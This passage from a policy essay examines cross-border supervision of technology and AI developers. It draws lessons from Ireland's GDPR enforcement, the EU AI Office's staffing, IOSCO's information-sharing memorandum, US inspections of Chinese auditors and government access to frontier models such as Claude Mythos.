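A lead authority also has to supervise organisations in its own country. The Irish regulator completed four large inquiries in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. The list of fines shows that one concerned TikTok and the others a university, a public training body and a government department. People in Ireland have as much right to protection from their own government as other Europeans have to protection from TikTok, so making one national regulator responsible for so many foreign companies creates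 a conflict over its time.

But lack of money can't explain everything. Spain's regulator, on a budget of €15.8 million, sent its European counterparts 41 draft decisions in the three years to May 2021, while Ireland's sent four. By 2022 the Irish regulator's budget had reached about €23 million, one of the five largest in the EU and nearly five times its 2016 level. Ryan concluded that funding did not appear to be the main problem. However, the comparison with Spain is unfair to Ireland, because a case about a hotel's marketing emails takes much less work than one about how Facebook targets its advertising.

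### Ireland's interest in keeping the companies

Foreign multinationals employ hundreds of thousands of people in Ireland and pay most of its corporation tax. A regulator can see without being told by a minister that the country would suffer if they left.

The best evidence of Irish leniency is how often the Board has overruled Ireland. Ryan calculated that by May 2023 the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's final decisions in cross-border investigations (six of eight), each time because other regulators wanted tougher action. It had overruled only one other country, and only once.

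One of these disputes concerned personalised advertising on Facebook. In its draft decision, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for such advertising, but proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for not explaining this clearly enough. The Board rejected Meta's argument, and the Irish regulator then fined the company €210 million for Facebook and another €180 million for Instagram. A staff shortage might explain why the case took four years, but not why the proposed fine was low, since proposing a higher one would have taken no more staff. The Irish regulator may have read the law differently from the Board. A majority of the Board can be wrong, and Meta is still challenging the result in court.

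Critics also point to how often Ireland settles. Ryan reported that it used amicable resolution to close 83% of its cross-border complaints. In 2025 it still settled about 78% of those it concluded. The Board's guidelines advise against settling with repeat offenders or when a problem probably affects many people. But an overloaded regulator would also settle many complaints, because settling is quick and often gets the complainant what they wanted.

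Several facts count against the idea that Ireland was protecting the companies. It has fined them far more than any other country, and other regulators did not dispute its 2025 fine on TikTok. The justice committee of Ireland's parliament urged the regulator in 2021 to concentrate on enforcement instead of guidance. Rauhofer also describes Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon that year. Luxembourg imposed it even though the country is smaller than Ireland and hosts Amazon's European headquarters, and its regulator had much less money than Ireland's. Britain hosted few of these headquarters, but its regulator closed a complaint about online advertising even though the regulator's own report had found serious problems.

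The large fines would be stronger evidence if companies had paid more of them. Only about €20 million of the €4.5 billion in fines has reached the Irish government, mostly because under Irish law a fine is not payable until a court confirms it. The regulator has to ask for that confirmation even if the company doesn't appeal, and the company then has 28 days to pay. The money goes to the Irish treasury, so the government has some reason to want large fines, though it collects far more than €4.5 billion in corporation tax every year.

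### What other regulators may do

A slow or lenient lead authority would matter less if others could take over its cases. In 2015, Belgium's privacy regulator sued Facebook for tracking people in Belgium across other websites, including people who had never opened an account. Facebook argued that once the GDPR applied, only Ireland's regulator could pursue it. The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed in June 2021, ruling that the lead authority normally has the power to decide cross-border cases and that other regulators may act only in situations the GDPR sets out.

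Rauhofer explains the main exceptions. A regulator can ask to handle a complaint that concerns only a company's office in its own country, or that substantially affects people only there. It can also take temporary measures in an urgent case or when the lead authority has ignored its request for information. These exceptions rarely cover a practice that affects every Facebook user in Europe in the same way.

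Hamburg's regulator tested the urgency exception in 2021. It temporarily banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data and asked the Board to order a permanent ban. The Board saw a high likelihood of infringements but refused, and asked Ireland's regulator to investigate as a priority.

In January 2025, the EU's General Court gave the other regulators more influence. The Board had told Ireland, in its decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to investigate further, including whether the companies used sensitive personal data. Ireland argued that the Board could not direct its investigations. The court disagreed and ruled that the Board can require a lead authority to widen an investigation when another regulator has properly objected to a gap in the draft. The lead authority can no longer keep an issue out of a case just by leaving it out of the draft, but it still decides when to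 produce the draft.

These legal limits explain why Ireland's slow or lenient enforcement affected the rest of Europe, but not why it was slow or lenient. The evidence suggests that the Irish regulator was overloaded, particularly in the early years, and that it read the law more leniently than most of its counterparts. It doesn't establish that Ireland's economic interests caused the leniency.

### If home states led on AI

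If each developer answered mainly to the government where it is based, California would be the lead authority for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. If a federal law replaced California's, the federal government would take over. Either way, one government would supervise a larger share of the leading AI developers than Ireland does of the large technology companies, and it would do so for users worldwide.

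China would be the other main lead authority. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that in July 2026 developers ranked Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a blind coding leaderboard. A host state that trusted American supervision would still have to decide whether to rely on Chinese supervision.

The United States has advantages that Ireland lacked. Many of the world's experts on frontier models already live there, and the models' developers do most of their work there. But it has a stronger reason than Ireland to be lenient, because it sees its AI developers as central to its military strength and its competition with China.

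No developer chose California for its AI regulator. A company can't escape SB 53 just by moving, because the law doesn't depend on where a developer is based. But if other countries deferred to the state where a developer has its headquarters, the developer could change its supervisor by moving its head office to Texas while its researchers stayed in San Francisco. A rule based on where staff train and test models would be harder to manipulate.

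### The AI Office as the only supervisor

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a developer gains nothing by putting its European headquarters in a lenient country.

A 2026 amending law, the digital omnibus, extended this approach from models to some of the products built on them. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the AI Office now oversees AI systems built by the provider of the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise a medical assistant that OpenAI built on its own model, but a German authority would normally supervise one that a German company built on the same model.

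*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. A different Commission team enforces that law. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

Centralisation gives a small office a lot of work. The Next Web reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen gave a member of the European Parliament a slightly higher official figure for the AI safety unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, compares the office with Britain's AI Security Institute. The European Commission's *Job opportunities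 within the AI Office* (2026) lists planned recruitment.

| Body | Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | 2026 | More than 140 | Agence Europe |
| Its AI safety unit | 2026 | 36 to just over 40 | The Next Web; Agence Europe |
| Its safety and compliance units together | July 2026 | 71 | Politis |
| Extra posts in those two units | During 2027, if the budget allows | About 40 | European Commission |
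| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | Transformer |

The AI Office has 71 people in its two enforcement units, about two for each company that received its first requests for information, and some of those staff have other work. The new posts would bring the total to about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200. Lawfare cites the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

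New staff may reach the EU's AI Office later than some reports suggested. McNeil (2026) wrote on 31 July, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the EU was adding 38 people to the office, who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, described an earlier plan to hire 53 people to work on centralising enforcement.

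The EU's AI Office has trouble recruiting, and money is only part of the reason. The Commission's new posts are open only to EU citizens and come with one-year contracts, which it can extend to six years in total. Transformer found lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's earlier advertisements, while technical staff at leading developers can earn more than a million dollars. Some applicants took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. The British institute can pay more than most of the civil service and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two AI Office employees moved to it in 2025. It has the larger team, but it is not a regulator and lacks the EU's powers to fine developers and demand their documents.

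The AI Office is also exposed to political pressure. The EU's treaties require data protection regulators such as Ireland's to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI companies. Uuk summarises *New York Times* reporting from September that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. The Commission doesn't depend on OpenAI for taxes, so it has less reason than Ireland to favour a particular company, but it has more reason to worry about the US government.

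No national regulator can step in if staff shortages or political pressure stop the AI Office from acting. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and Politis describes ways for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model to complain. These requests and complaints make it harder for the Commission to ignore a problem, but they do not oblige it to open a case. A better arrangement would keep one main supervisor but let national authorities take temporary measures if it failed to act by a deadline.

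### Data protection as a second route

Data protection law gives national authorities another way to supervise AI developers, because developers train models on personal data and collect more of it from users. These cases still go mainly to the Irish regulator. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator asked it to. That September the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks of its PaLM 2 model, and in April 2025 it opened another into the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models.

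Data protection law has limited overlap with AI safety. A data protection authority can ask whether a developer had the right to use someone's posts, but it has no general power to check whether a model can help make a weapon or escape from a test. Where the law does apply, it gives Europe a second regulator that can act when the AI Office doesn't, but it also adds work for an authority that already had a backlog.

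### Telling capture from overload

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it supervises instead of the public. Captured and overloaded regulators can both leave a case open for years, so counting unfinished cases doesn't show which kind a regulator is. How the regulator handles each case would be better evidence.

More money should help an overloaded regulator finish its largest cases, but do little for a captured one. Ireland's record partly fits an overloaded regulator. Its fines on large technology companies rose from €450,000 in 2020 to €1.55 billion in 2023, after several years of growth in its budget and staff. But the Board had pushed some of those fines up, so the amounts overstate the effect of that growth.

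The direction of a regulator's mistakes is more revealing. An understaffed regulator's draft decisions should sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient. If they are repeatedly too lenient, especially towards the companies that employ the most people locally, understaffing is a poor explanation. Ireland's early drafts were repeatedly too lenient, but there were too few to show whether a company's importance to the economy made a difference.

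Records of how each case progressed would help most in telling overload from capture. Ryan and Toner wanted regulators to publish, every quarter, how many days each case took to reach a draft decision and a final one, and how often they used each power. A case that waited a year for an investigator would point to overload. It would point to capture if senior officials had reduced a large fine recommended by investigators without a legal reason for doing so. An independent review could look for both, but Ryan reported in 2023 that the Irish government was resisting such a review.

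The same records would be useful for the AI Office, as would a comparison of how it treats Mistral and its American competitors in similar cases, and a check on whether cases slow down after threats from Washington. If the office fills its new posts in 2027 and still has not evaluated any frontier models a year later, a staff shortage will no longer be a convincing excuse.

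## Can a regulator get evidence held abroad?

A frontier developer keeps most of its test results, internal reports and models in the country where it is based. A regulator elsewhere can order the company to hand them over, but it can't search the company's offices if the response looks incomplete. Securities regulators have had this problem for decades, because a person in Madrid can trade on inside information through a broker in Singapore. They now exchange information thousands of times a year under a non-binding arrangement. It works well for bank and trading records, but it didn't give American inspectors access to Chinese auditors' files. China granted access only after the United States threatened to expel Chinese companies from its stock exchanges.

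### One memorandum for every securities regulator

In *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board with two of his academic studies attached, Silvers (2021) explains that the older methods worked poorly. A court could send a letter rogatory, which asks a foreign court for help, but it went through diplomatic channels and could take years. Mutual legal assistance treaties cover criminal cases, but most securities investigations are civil. From the 1980s, pairs of regulators signed memoranda of understanding, but in the early ones they routinely acknowledged that neither side yet had the legal power to share what the other wanted.

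After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to trace terrorists' money. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which most national securities regulators belong, responded in 2002 with a single memorandum for all its members to sign.

Suppose Spain's regulator suspects that someone bought shares through a Singapore broker just before a takeover bid. It writes to Singapore's regulator with the facts, the law that the buyer may have broken and the records it wants. Singapore's regulator uses its own powers to get those records from the broker and the bank. The records should show who placed the order, who really owns the account, what the shares cost and where the money went. Singapore's regulator may also interview people, but the 2002 text requires only that it be able to take voluntary statements. Spain's regulator doesn't have to send an official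 or go to court.

The Spanish regulator may use the material for the investigation it described and for civil, administrative or criminal proceedings that follow from it. It needs Singapore's written consent for any other use. Both regulators must keep the request and the material confidential. If a court orders the Spanish regulator to disclose them, the regulator must warn Singapore first and claim any legal exemption it can.

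Singapore may refuse on any of four grounds, which IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) repeats in nearly the same words as the 2002 text:

- Helping would break its own law.
- It has already begun a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or has already punished them.
- The request doesn't follow the memorandum's rules.
- Helping would be against the public or national interest.

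It may not refuse just because the conduct would be legal in Singapore, and it has to explain a refusal in writing. However, the last ground is broad, and no court can review how a regulator uses it.

### Changing the law to sign a text that isn't binding

IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the 2002 memorandum is not intended to create legal obligations or override domestic law, so a regulator that ignores a request breaks no treaty. But a regulator can sign only after showing that its country's law allows it to do what signatories promise.

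An applicant answers nine questions and attaches the relevant laws. The questions include whether it can obtain bank records, whether it can share them with a foreign regulator, and whether any secrecy law or blocking statute (a law that forbids handing evidence to foreign authorities) prevents it from doing either. A team of regulators from other countries checks the answers. A larger screening group reviews the team's report, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies make the final decision.

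Many applicants failed at first. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct* reported that when 67 jurisdictions had signed, another 43 had completed the process but still had obstacles to remove. IOSCO lists such regulators separately, as committed to seeking the powers they lack. Several kinds of law could create these obstacles, and countries often removed them by passing an information gateway, a legal provision that allows information to be shared.

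They had good reasons to do this. According to Silvers, IOSCO gave its members five years from 2005 to sign or risk losing their votes, and the International Monetary Fund considers membership when it assesses a country's financial system. A regulator that already wanted more powers could also use the application to persuade its parliament to grant them. So although the memorandum is not legally binding, it led countries to change their laws.

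IOSCO's information-sharing memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to IOSCO (2022), and 130 of 157 eligible members had signed by the end of 2024. IOSCO counts 131 in its work programme for 2026, and Mondo Visione reports that Belize joined at the annual meeting that May. Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, compared with 526 times in 2006, according to IOSCO. The memorandum isn't mainly an American tool, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made fewer than 600 of the 4,803 requests in 2017. The totals don't show how many requests regulators refused or how long the answers took.

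If a regulator stops cooperating, any other signatory can complain to a monitoring group made up of all signatories. The three chairs can expel the regulator after hearing its side. In 2024 IOSCO adopted a handbook with time limits for handling these complaints.

### Audit papers, frozen assets and phone records

By 2016 the first memorandum no longer covered everything that investigators needed, so IOSCO wrote an enhanced version. A signatory to the newer text must be able to do more for a foreign regulator:

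- obtain audit papers, the records of what a company's auditors checked and why they accepted its figures
- compel a person to attend an interview and, where its law permits, to testify
- freeze money or other assets where its law permits, or otherwise tell the foreign regulator about them and help it use the local courts

Some signatories also promise to obtain telephone and internet companies' records of who contacted whom and when, and who held an account. They can also supply recordings of calls and messages, but only if firms they regulate, such as brokers, kept them. IOSCO created a second tier for regulators that can meet the other requirements but can't get the telephone and internet records.

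Far fewer regulators have joined the Enhanced MOU. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain brought the total to 30 when they signed in May 2025. IOSCO had expected faster growth and set up a working group to find out why eligible members weren't applying. One likely reason is that the newer powers are more intrusive. A parliament that lets its regulator copy a broker's trading records for a foreign counterpart may hesitate to let it freeze someone's savings or trace their phone calls. Much of the evidence an AI regulator would want, such as engineers' messages about a failed test, is closer to phone records than to trading records.

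### Did the memorandum change anything?

One of the studies attached to Silvers's letter was published in 2020 and covered 1,652 US-listed foreign companies from 59 countries between 1995 and 2010. Regulators applied to join the memorandum in different years, so Silvers could compare companies whose home regulator had applied with those whose regulator had not. Each observation is one company in one year.

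| Home regulator's position | Company-years | With SEC enforcement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not applied | 8,292 | 52 | 0.63% |
| Had applied | 6,300 | 121 | 1.92% |

These raw figures exaggerate the effect, because the SEC was taking more action against foreign companies in the later years anyway. After accounting for factors such as company size and past lawsuits, Silvers found that the odds of enforcement were 2.79 times as high once the home regulator had applied. When he also accounted for differences between countries and years, the odds were 2.18 times as high.

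He then examined share trading around the world. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for a share tends to widen when they fear trading against someone with inside information. For companies listed abroad, this gap narrowed by 18% to 35%, compared with purely domestic shares in the same markets, once the regulators in both countries had signed.

Investors also appear to have responded. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) studied mutual fund holdings and found that, in countries that signed, foreign investment in companies that also had an American listing rose by $110 billion relative to companies without one. An earlier version, which used 1,232 funds with $2.2 trillion of investments, found that American funds increased their holdings of such companies by 2% and other funds by 7%, according to Chicago Booth Review's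 *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018). The gains were concentrated where the SEC had authority, with foreign ownership rising for American-traded certificates registered with the SEC but not for unregistered ones.

Another study by Silvers found that cross-border investment between two countries rose by 11% when both had signed, and Silvers (2024) also found more cross-border mergers.

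None of these studies had data on the requests, which are confidential, so they can't show that a particular document from abroad made a case possible. They also can't fully separate the effect of the memorandum from the effect of the laws that countries changed in order to join. More enforcement doesn't prove that there was less fraud, and the movement of investors' money shows what they expected of regulators, which may differ from what regulators achieved. Still, coincidence is an unlikely explanation because countries joined at different times. The results are good evidence that a promise without legal force can be useful, at least where both regulators want to catch the same kind of wrongdoer.

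### China and the auditors' files

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the audit papers. Dozens of countries allowed these inspections, but China refused them for mainland firms and for Hong Kong firms' work on mainland companies. It argued that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections on its territory violated its sovereignty.

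China's securities regulator signed IOSCO's memorandum in 2007. This did little to help the American board, which wanted routine inspections, because the memorandum deals with requests about suspected violations. The memorandum's 2002 text also didn't list audit papers among the records a signatory had to supply. A separate 2013 memorandum between the board and the Chinese authorities covered documents for investigations, but the board later complained that China had not cooperated enough to give it timely access.

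The SEC tried pressuring the auditors. In 2014 an administrative judge ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese members of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers that they believed Chinese law forbade them to hand over. The firms settled the next year for $500,000 each, but the two countries' laws still conflicted. China tightened its restrictions in 2020 with a revised securities law that forbade anyone to give documents about securities business to foreigners without official approval.

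A month after that law took effect, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

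A securities lawyer warned in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation* that making stock market listings conditional on inspection access could turn regulators away from protecting investors and towards politics. But the threat of delisting gave China a reason to negotiate, because more than 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, were listed in the United States. In December 2021 the board formally declared that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which started the countdown to delisting.

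The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. It allowed the board to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, to see complete audit papers, and to interview the staff who had done the work. Inspectors could view a few sensitive items, such as personal data, but could not keep copies. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the agreement easier for China to accept, since their audit files were probably among the most sensitive.

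More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December the board withdrew its declaration, and the following May it published its first findings. It had reviewed four audits by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of the eight, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The sample was small, and because the board picks audits that look risky, the share of bad audits among all Chinese companies was probably lower. Still, nobody outside China could have known about these failures before the inspections. In November 2023 the board fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because their staff had shared answers to training tests.

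The agreement has not ended American suspicion. The D&O Diary's *SEC Enforcement Actions Decline But Foreign Cos. Should Remain Vigilant* (2025) reports that the SEC formed a cross-border task force in September 2025, focusing particularly on companies from China and the auditors and underwriters that help them reach American investors. In 2026 the inspections still depend on Chinese consent and an American threat. If China blocked access to the files again, the board could make a new declaration, and the two-year period would restart.

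Beijing disliked foreign inspectors but had a reason to accept them, because Chinese companies wanted to stay on American exchanges. It still did so only twenty years after the board was created. The EU could make a similar threat to developers that want European customers, but a country with a small AI market could not.

### What an AI regulator would need to see

Brokers and auditors keep similar records everywhere because the law requires it, and IOSCO asks each applicant to prove that its own law does. AI developers have no equivalent requirement. One may save every step an agent took during a test, while another saves only the final score. A regulator therefore needs rules on what developers must record before it can usefully request those records.

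Five kinds of evidence matter most. Some of them are also available from a source outside the developer, so a regulator can compare the two.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main obstacles | Possible second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | What the developer knew about a dangerous ability | Trade secrets; security classification | Outside evaluators; public AI institutes |
| Logs of a model's actions | How an incident happened | Users' personal data; short storage periods | The victim's own logs |
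| Internal risk reports and messages | Which warnings managers saw | Trade secrets; lawyers' confidentiality | Whistleblowers |
| Access to the running model | What the model can do now | Security; the developer controls the version | Customers, for a released version |
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The same, without relying on the developer's servers | Theft; export controls | None, unless the developer has published them |

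Trade secrets are the most common objection but probably the easiest to overcome. Regulators routinely handle secret formulas and merger plans, and they face penalties for leaking them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect such material and to request only what it strictly needs.

Classified evidence is harder to get. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon needs information that governments keep secret, so the results may be secret too. The US government might know that a model failed such a test but be unable to tell the Commission why. It could still share only its conclusion, but the Commission would have to accept that without seeing the evidence, and a court reviewing a fine would want more evidence.

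Logs often contain conversations with users, and data protection law limits where a company or regulator can send them. Securities regulators had the same problem, and in 2019 they agreed on an arrangement that sets safeguards for sending personal data from Europe to regulators elsewhere. By the end of 2024, 63 of them had signed it. A network of AI regulators would need something similar.

Blocking statutes matter most for Chinese developers. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. If the AI Office asked Moonshot for records of its safety tests, the company could be fined in Europe if it refused and penalised in China if it complied without approval. The United States has no general law of this kind. But it has used export controls to restrict a particular model, Anthropic's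 Mythos 5, so a developer might need a licence to send the weights of such a model to a foreign regulator.

Regulators seldom need the weights. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may test a model through an API, a connection that lets the Commission's software send questions to the developer's servers and receive the answers. The model then stays in California. But the developer runs the servers, so it can watch the tests and could connect the Commission to a safer version. The Act also allows the Commission to request source code. An intermediate option, modelled on the Hong Kong inspections, would be for European experts to examine the model on secure computers in the developer's building and leave without a copy.

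Companies that rent out computing power could be a second source of evidence, much as banks are in a securities case. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a company can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation it used, largely from data the company already has for billing and operations. A regulator could use this information to check a developer's claim to be below a legal threshold. But the company could not tell which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data. These companies are also less independent of the developers than a bank would be. Google runs its own data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with the companies that supply their computing power.

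A host state could instead require contracts that promise access. Banks' contracts with foreign technology suppliers already give supervisors the right to inspect the suppliers' records. Silvers warned in his letter that conflicts between the two countries' laws would probably make such clauses useless when a supervisor needed them. He suggested that supervisors list the countries whose authorities supervise suppliers well or cooperate reliably, and let banks use only suppliers in those countries for important services. A similar list for AI would resemble Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole jurisdictions. A strict list might leave out the United States, China or both, which would be awkward for most host states.

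### Who got to test Claude Mythos

Developers share their models unevenly with governments, as a case from 2026 shows. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software. The company had discussed the model's abilities with US officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it and published results the same month. The EU could not test it, despite having about 450 million people and a law covering such models.

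LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to its model. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model's risks with parliamentarians and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would ensure it got access "if needed".

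OpenAI saw an opportunity, and the week after the hearing it offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's discussions with governments. OpenAI also began contacting member states. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos with the EU in June, about two months after the British tests.

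| Government | Mythos in spring 2026 | OpenAI's models | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Officials discussed its abilities with Anthropic from the start | Testing before release since 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
| United Kingdom | Tested in April | Testing before release since 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
| EU | No access in May; Anthropic agreed in June | Offered in May | Voluntary until 2 August, then the AI Act |

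The British institute got access first, though it had no power to compel a developer. It had a large technical staff and had worked with both companies for years, and Anthropic could benefit from its findings. It also couldn't fine anyone, so giving it access was less risky for the company. The EU had a far bigger market but fewer testers, and its powers were not yet in force. Their approaching start date and months of public pressure may each have helped change Anthropic's mind in June, but no public evidence shows which mattered more.

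A company that gives access voluntarily can set conditions, choose the timing and withdraw the offer later, and it has most reason to do so when it expects bad results. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the parliamentarians that doing without Mythos for the time being was not a "doomsday" for European security. That was reasonable for a delay of a few months, but a government that has to decide whether a model is safe to sell can't wait until the developer is ready to give access.

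### Passing evidence from one government to another

If either the British institute or the EU found something alarming, the other would benefit from seeing it. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and respect international and trade agreements, and the two sides must already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

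With such an arrangement, the Commission could tell Australia what OpenAI had said about its agents' break-ins, or send Korea the results of a model evaluation. The article allows the Commission to share this information but does not require it to. The article also refers to "regulatory authorities", which may exclude the American and British institutes because they test models but do not regulate. Australia would qualify more clearly once it created its planned regulator.

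The gateway controls only what leaves the EU, and foreign law determines whether EU regulators can get information in return. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. A developer could agree to let two regulators compare its files, as merging companies often do in antitrust cases, but it would have little reason to if either was preparing to fine it.

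An AI memorandum modelled on IOSCO's could fill these gaps, and IOSCO's screening process would be the part most worth copying. To pass, governments would have to show that their AI regulator could compel a developer to hand over test results and could send them abroad. Those that failed would learn which laws they needed to change. The United States could not currently pass at federal level, because it has no law like the AI Act that lets a federal agency demand a frontier developer's safety records.

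The exchange would also be lopsided. Spain helps Singapore today partly because it may need Singapore's help next month, but in AI nearly every request would go to the United States or China. Requesting countries would have to offer something else in return, such as their own test results, incident reports from their hospitals and power companies, or early warning of attacks that used a model.

### Asking an American court

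Even governments with a binding treaty can refuse to help. French prosecutors have been investigating the social media company X and its chatbot, Grok, and police searched X's Paris office in February 2026. In April the US Justice Department reportedly refused the prosecutors' request for help, accusing them of using criminal law to regulate speech that the American constitution protects. The mutual legal assistance treaty between France and the United States lets either side refuse a request that would harm its essential interests. Without American permission, the French could search the Paris office but could not collect records held only in the United States.

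A request for evidence in a foreign inquiry can also go directly to an American judge. A federal statute lets a court order anyone in its district to give testimony or documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The main case on this statute began in 2000, when the chip maker AMD complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was abusing its dominance. AMD wanted the Commission to see documents that Intel had produced in an unrelated American lawsuit. The Commission declined to ask for them, so AMD asked a court in California to order Intel to hand them over.

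The US Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the district court had the power to help. The European Commission counted as a tribunal because it decides at first instance whether a company has broken competition law, and the EU courts then review its decision on the evidence it collected. A complainant such as AMD could apply even though it was not formally a party. The foreign case only had to be reasonably likely, and the documents did not have to be obtainable by the Commission under European law.

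Having the power doesn't oblige a judge to use it. The Supreme Court listed four matters for judges to weigh:

1. whether the person with the evidence is a party to the foreign case, since the foreign tribunal can then demand it directly
2. whether the foreign tribunal would welcome American help
3. whether the request is an attempt to get around limits on evidence in the foreign country or the United States
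4. whether it is too intrusive or burdensome

AMD won the ruling but never got the documents. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that it didn't want them, partly because it feared that companies would use American courts to interfere with its investigations. When the case returned to California, the judge rejected AMD's request in full. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 without the documents, though the EU courts later annulled the fine.

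The AI Office would probably count as a tribunal when deciding whether to fine a developer, because the EU courts review those decisions in much the same way. Routine supervision would probably not qualify when no case is expected. The first of the four matters would also count against an order to OpenAI or Anthropic, since the AI Office can demand documents from them itself and punish a refusal. The statute would be more useful against someone outside the case, such as a cloud company in Seattle that rented out the computers for a test or an evaluator in Berkeley that warned the developer about a model. The Justice Department could object, but a judge would decide whether to grant the order.

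## Does cooperation last when governments want different outcomes?

Even when a regulator has all the evidence it needs, the developer's home government may want a different outcome. Antitrust authorities have long dealt with this problem. The United States signed its first antitrust cooperation agreement in 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Experience with International Antitrust Enforcement Cooperation*, and later agreements have left each side free to decide its own cases. That freedom helps explain why cooperation survived two bitter disputes between the United States and the EU, over aircraft makers in 1997 and jet engines in 2001, but it also meant that cooperation couldn't settle either one.

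### Notifying, considering and asking

The simplest tool is notification, in which an authority tells its counterpart in another country that a case may affect that country's important interests. OECD/ICN (2021), a joint report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Competition Network, surveyed 62 authorities in economies that produce about 80% of world output. Of those that answered, 54% had notified an authority outside their own regional network, up from 32% in 2012. Some saw little use in formal notices sent through diplomats, because officials who know each other can call instead.

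Comity, or weighing the other country's interests, goes further. The EU and the United Kingdom signed a competition agreement in February 2026, but it had not entered into force when Britain published the text that April. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026) requires each authority to give "careful consideration" to the other side's important interests, but only as far as its own interests and law allow. If one side thinks the other has ignored this duty, it can't use the dispute procedure in their trade agreement.

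Public examples of an authority giving way to another country's interests are hard to find, according to OECD/ICN. Authorities more often drop a demand because a foreign remedy has already solved their problem. In 2014, Canada took no action against the tyre maker Continental's purchase of Veyance because the remedy the companies had agreed with the US Justice Department also protected Canadian customers. About three quarters of the authorities that answered had taken foreign remedies into account or would.

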